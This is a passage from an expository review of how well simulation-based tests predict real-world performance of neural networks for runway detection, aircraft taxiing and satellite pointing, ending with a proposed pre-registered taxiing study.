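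The analysis assumes an open loop, in which the system's output does not affect its later inputs. This assumption is reasonable for a warning to a pilot, but it excludes steering, where the biased network causes harm. Later work on landing found a similar loss between components. Klushyn and colleagues' uncertainty estimates fitted the runway corners better than the aircraft positions.

### From synthetic images to real runways

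Simulated images can differ from real ones in the appearance of objects, the weather, the camera and the background. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) calls the resulting loss of performance the synthetic-to-real gap. The main public dataset for measuring this gap on runways is *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023). Its training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways, all generated from Google Earth. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways not in the training set, and 103 hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings. A later release has more than 1,800 real frames.

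The real frames don't include the aircraft's position, so researchers can use them to check whether a network finds the runway but not how far off its position estimate is.

*YOLO-RWY* (2024) measured the gap for a runway detector trained only on LARD's synthetic images. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds the runway and draws a tight box around it. "Starting model" is the standard detector that the researchers modified.

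| Detector | Synthetic images | Ordinary real images | Difficult real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.754 | 0.586 | 0.348 |
| Starting model, with distorted images in training | 0.749 | 0.600 | 0.381 |
| YOLO-RWY | 0.760 | 0.611 | 0.413 |
| YOLO-RWY, tested at double resolution | 0.785 | 0.744 | 0.517 |
| YOLO-RWY, trained and tested at double resolution | 0.848 | 0.750 | 0.489 |

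The gap depends on the test resolution as well as the simulator. Doubling the resolution, without retraining, cut the gap from 0.149 to 0.041 on ordinary real images. Much of the original gap probably came from runways that were too small in the picture rather than from unrealistic scenery.

The synthetic score also ranks some designs wrongly. Adding distorted images to the training set lowered the synthetic score slightly but improved both real scores. Training at double resolution raised the synthetic score by 0.063 but lowered the score on difficult real images by 0.028. Five other modifications left the synthetic score about the same or slightly better but made the detector worse on every real test set. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a team that relied on the synthetic score alone would have made several poor design choices.

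Simulators also differ from one another. In *LARD 2.0*, a detector trained only on images from X-Plane, the simulator that Fremont and colleagues used for TaxiNet, did well on X-Plane images and poorly on images from the four other sources. A detector trained on all five sources did best on average. The detectors ranked in the same order under two versions of the score, but often in a different order under a third, which also counted runways just outside the operational design domain as targets.

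Training on X-Plane images can still be useful for real flight. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), a study with Airbus, compared a detector trained on 10,000 daytime X-Plane images with one trained on 1,000 real ones. On real daytime photographs from eight new airports, they scored 59.0 and 58.6 out of 100 respectively. The X-Plane images covered 199 airports and the real ones only 19, so variety may have made up for the lack of realism. Both detectors had also been trained on ordinary photographs before the runway images.

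### From tested to untested conditions

A network that withstands one disturbance may fail under another, because different disturbances remove different features from the image. Suppose a network finds the runway by its white markings. Pixel noise mostly averages out over a marking that is dozens of pixels wide, so the network still finds the runway. Thick fog removes the contrast between the paint and the asphalt. At night the markings may be barely visible, and rows of lamps outline the runway instead. Engineers can't tell from a good score under noise which features the network relies on, so they can't use that score to predict how it would perform at night.

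Chigot and colleagues tested this case with 200 real daytime and 200 real night photographs from the same airports. None of the detectors had been trained on real night images.

| Training images | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, daytime only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both sets, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |

The first two detectors score almost equally by day, with the one trained on real images slightly ahead, but at night that detector is 28 points behind the other. A ranking from daytime tests would therefore have been a very poor guide to performance in night landings.

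The synthetic night images probably explain the improvement, but the study does not isolate their effect. It reports no night score for a detector trained only on synthetic daytime images, and such a detector might also have improved on 15.2 because its training images covered many more airports.

Runtime monitors have the same problem. The distribution monitor, for example, performed poorly under frosted blur. To find out how well scores generalise to other disturbances, a developer can leave out one disturbance at a time, predict its score from the others and compare the prediction with the measured score.

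### Predictions compared with flights

In the most detailed recent comparison between ground tests and flight, *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to point a sensor on a small satellite at a target while keeping the sensor at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. Before the flight, they ran thousands of tests in a simple simulator, ten tests with the satellite's type of processor in the loop, and eight that also included its attitude-control hardware. The processor tests revealed an error in how the software calculated its pointing commands.

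In orbit, the satellite behaved much as it did in all three kinds of ground test. The simulated attitude was usually within 5 degrees of the real one, and the largest differences came just after big turns. The team concludes that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. However, it produced the simulated curves after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, because these could not be known precisely days or weeks in advance. The close match is good evidence that the simulator is accurate, but it does not test whether the simulator can forecast a flight before it happens. The flight also involved no gusts or camera input, so it does not show whether simulations predict their effects.

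The same flight gave a small test of whether a metric can predict failure. A separate statistical model, fitted to simulations, used the network's internal values to estimate the chance that the network would meet its pointing requirements. When the team applied this model to the flight data, the estimate began to fall at about 900 seconds, almost six minutes before the satellite broke the requirement to point within 30 degrees of its target. The warning was useful, but this was a single event, and the network had correctly turned the satellite away from its target to avoid the Sun. Since the Sun's path is known in advance, a simple calculation might have given the same warning.

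Tests on aircraft have progressed less. *FalconWing* (2025) reports ten landing attempts by a very light indoor aeroplane that steered by camera. After the flights, the researchers replayed each attempt in their simulator from the same starting state. They tested curved approaches and large starting errors only in simulation, because the room was too small. In *Vision-in-the-loop Simulation for Deep Monocular Pose Estimation of UAV in Ocean Environment* (2025), a real drone flew while its position network received simulated pictures of a ship at sea. The network's estimates agreed with measurements from a motion-capture system. Such a test includes the drone's real movements but not real glare or spray.

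Tests on full-size aircraft are older and small. According to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), the FAA and the company Daedalean flew 18 approaches with a learned landing system in Florida in March 2021, to runways both in and outside the network's training data. Even if all 18 had succeeded, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would have been about 15% per approach. There seems to be no published flight test of a learned landing or taxiing function in which the team recorded numerical predictions beforehand and then reported how accurate they were.

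### Replies in defence of simulation

A simulator can rank systems correctly even when its scores are inaccurate. *DREAM* (2026) rebuilt a robot's workspace in simulation and tested three control policies on two tasks, both there and on the real robot. Simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low, but the simulation ranked the policies correctly on both tasks. With only three policies, random rankings would be correct on both tasks one time in 36, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The ranking can also change between simulation and reality, as it did for the runway detectors.

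A stronger reply is that a few real trials can correct the numbers. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a method called prediction-powered inference, which in its basic form calculates

estimate = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) over paired trials

Suppose a landing function succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated landings. The team also flies 50 real landings and simulates each one. The simulator predicts 46 successes, but six of those landings fail and only the other 40 succeed. The correction is therefore −6/50, or −12 percentage points, which lowers the estimated success rate from 90% to 78%. The standard error of this estimate is about 4.7 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for the 50 real landings alone.

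The correction removes the simulator's bias, but in this example the thousand simulations add little precision. They would add more if the simulator predicted individual landings better. The method has the same difficulty with rare failures as any other test.

Real data can also show where to look for failures. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) used a small number of runs on real hardware to correct failure predictions from a simulator. In two examples, the corrected predictions were 89% and 100% accurate, compared with 11% and 36% for simulation alone. Further training that included real landing images raised the runway detection score of *YOLO-RWY* on difficult real images from 0.413 to 0.582. Moss and colleagues recommend using recorded flights to learn how often each approach angle and distance occurs.

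Finally, predictions need not be perfect if operators check them in service. Suppose a team predicts that its taxiing function will hand over to the backup in 2% of runs, but it hands over in nine of the first 100. The prediction is almost certainly wrong, because if the true rate were 2%, nine or more handovers would occur in only about one in 5,000 sets of 100 runs. The operator can then restrict the function while the team investigates. This check works well for handovers, which are frequent and mostly harmless, but less well for rare accidents.

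### A study with predictions fixed before the flights

Taxiing would be a good place to test a resilience metric properly, because runs are short and a safety pilot can brake. A team could train eight versions of the network on different data, install each in turn on the same aircraft, and check whether each version's robustness score from simulated fog and glare predicts how often the aircraft strays more than 1.5 metres from the centreline.

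Before the first run, the team would give an independent body a frozen copy of the simulator, the score for each version, the predicted order, the predicted share of failed runs and the rules for analysing the results. After each run, the independent body could enter the measured wind, light and starting position and calculate the prediction itself. This would solve the problem Hobbs and colleagues faced, since nobody would have to know the conditions in advance and nobody could adjust the simulator afterwards.

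The runs should include conditions not used to develop the score, such as a wet runway at dusk or a dirty lens. The team should test the versions in random order, and the safety pilot should not know which one is steering. An independent system would have to record the aircraft's true position. The team should also make a second set of predictions from each network's average error on clear images. The robustness score would be worth calculating only if it predicted failures better than these predictions did.

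The number of runs per version matters more than the number of versions. If about 20% of runs fail, 50 runs per version could reliably separate only versions whose failure rates differ by at least about 16 percentage points. With 200 runs per version, that threshold falls to about 8 points. Testing eight versions 200 times each would take 1,600 runs, or about 13 hours of taxiing at 30 seconds per run, plus the time to reposition the aircraft. With eight versions, a rank correlation above about 0.74 between predicted and actual order would be unlikely to arise by chance.

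The team should report the correlation separately for each condition. If the score predicted the networks' order correctly in dry daylight but not on the wet runway, engineers could keep using it to compare networks for dry daylight operations and would need another way to choose one for rain.
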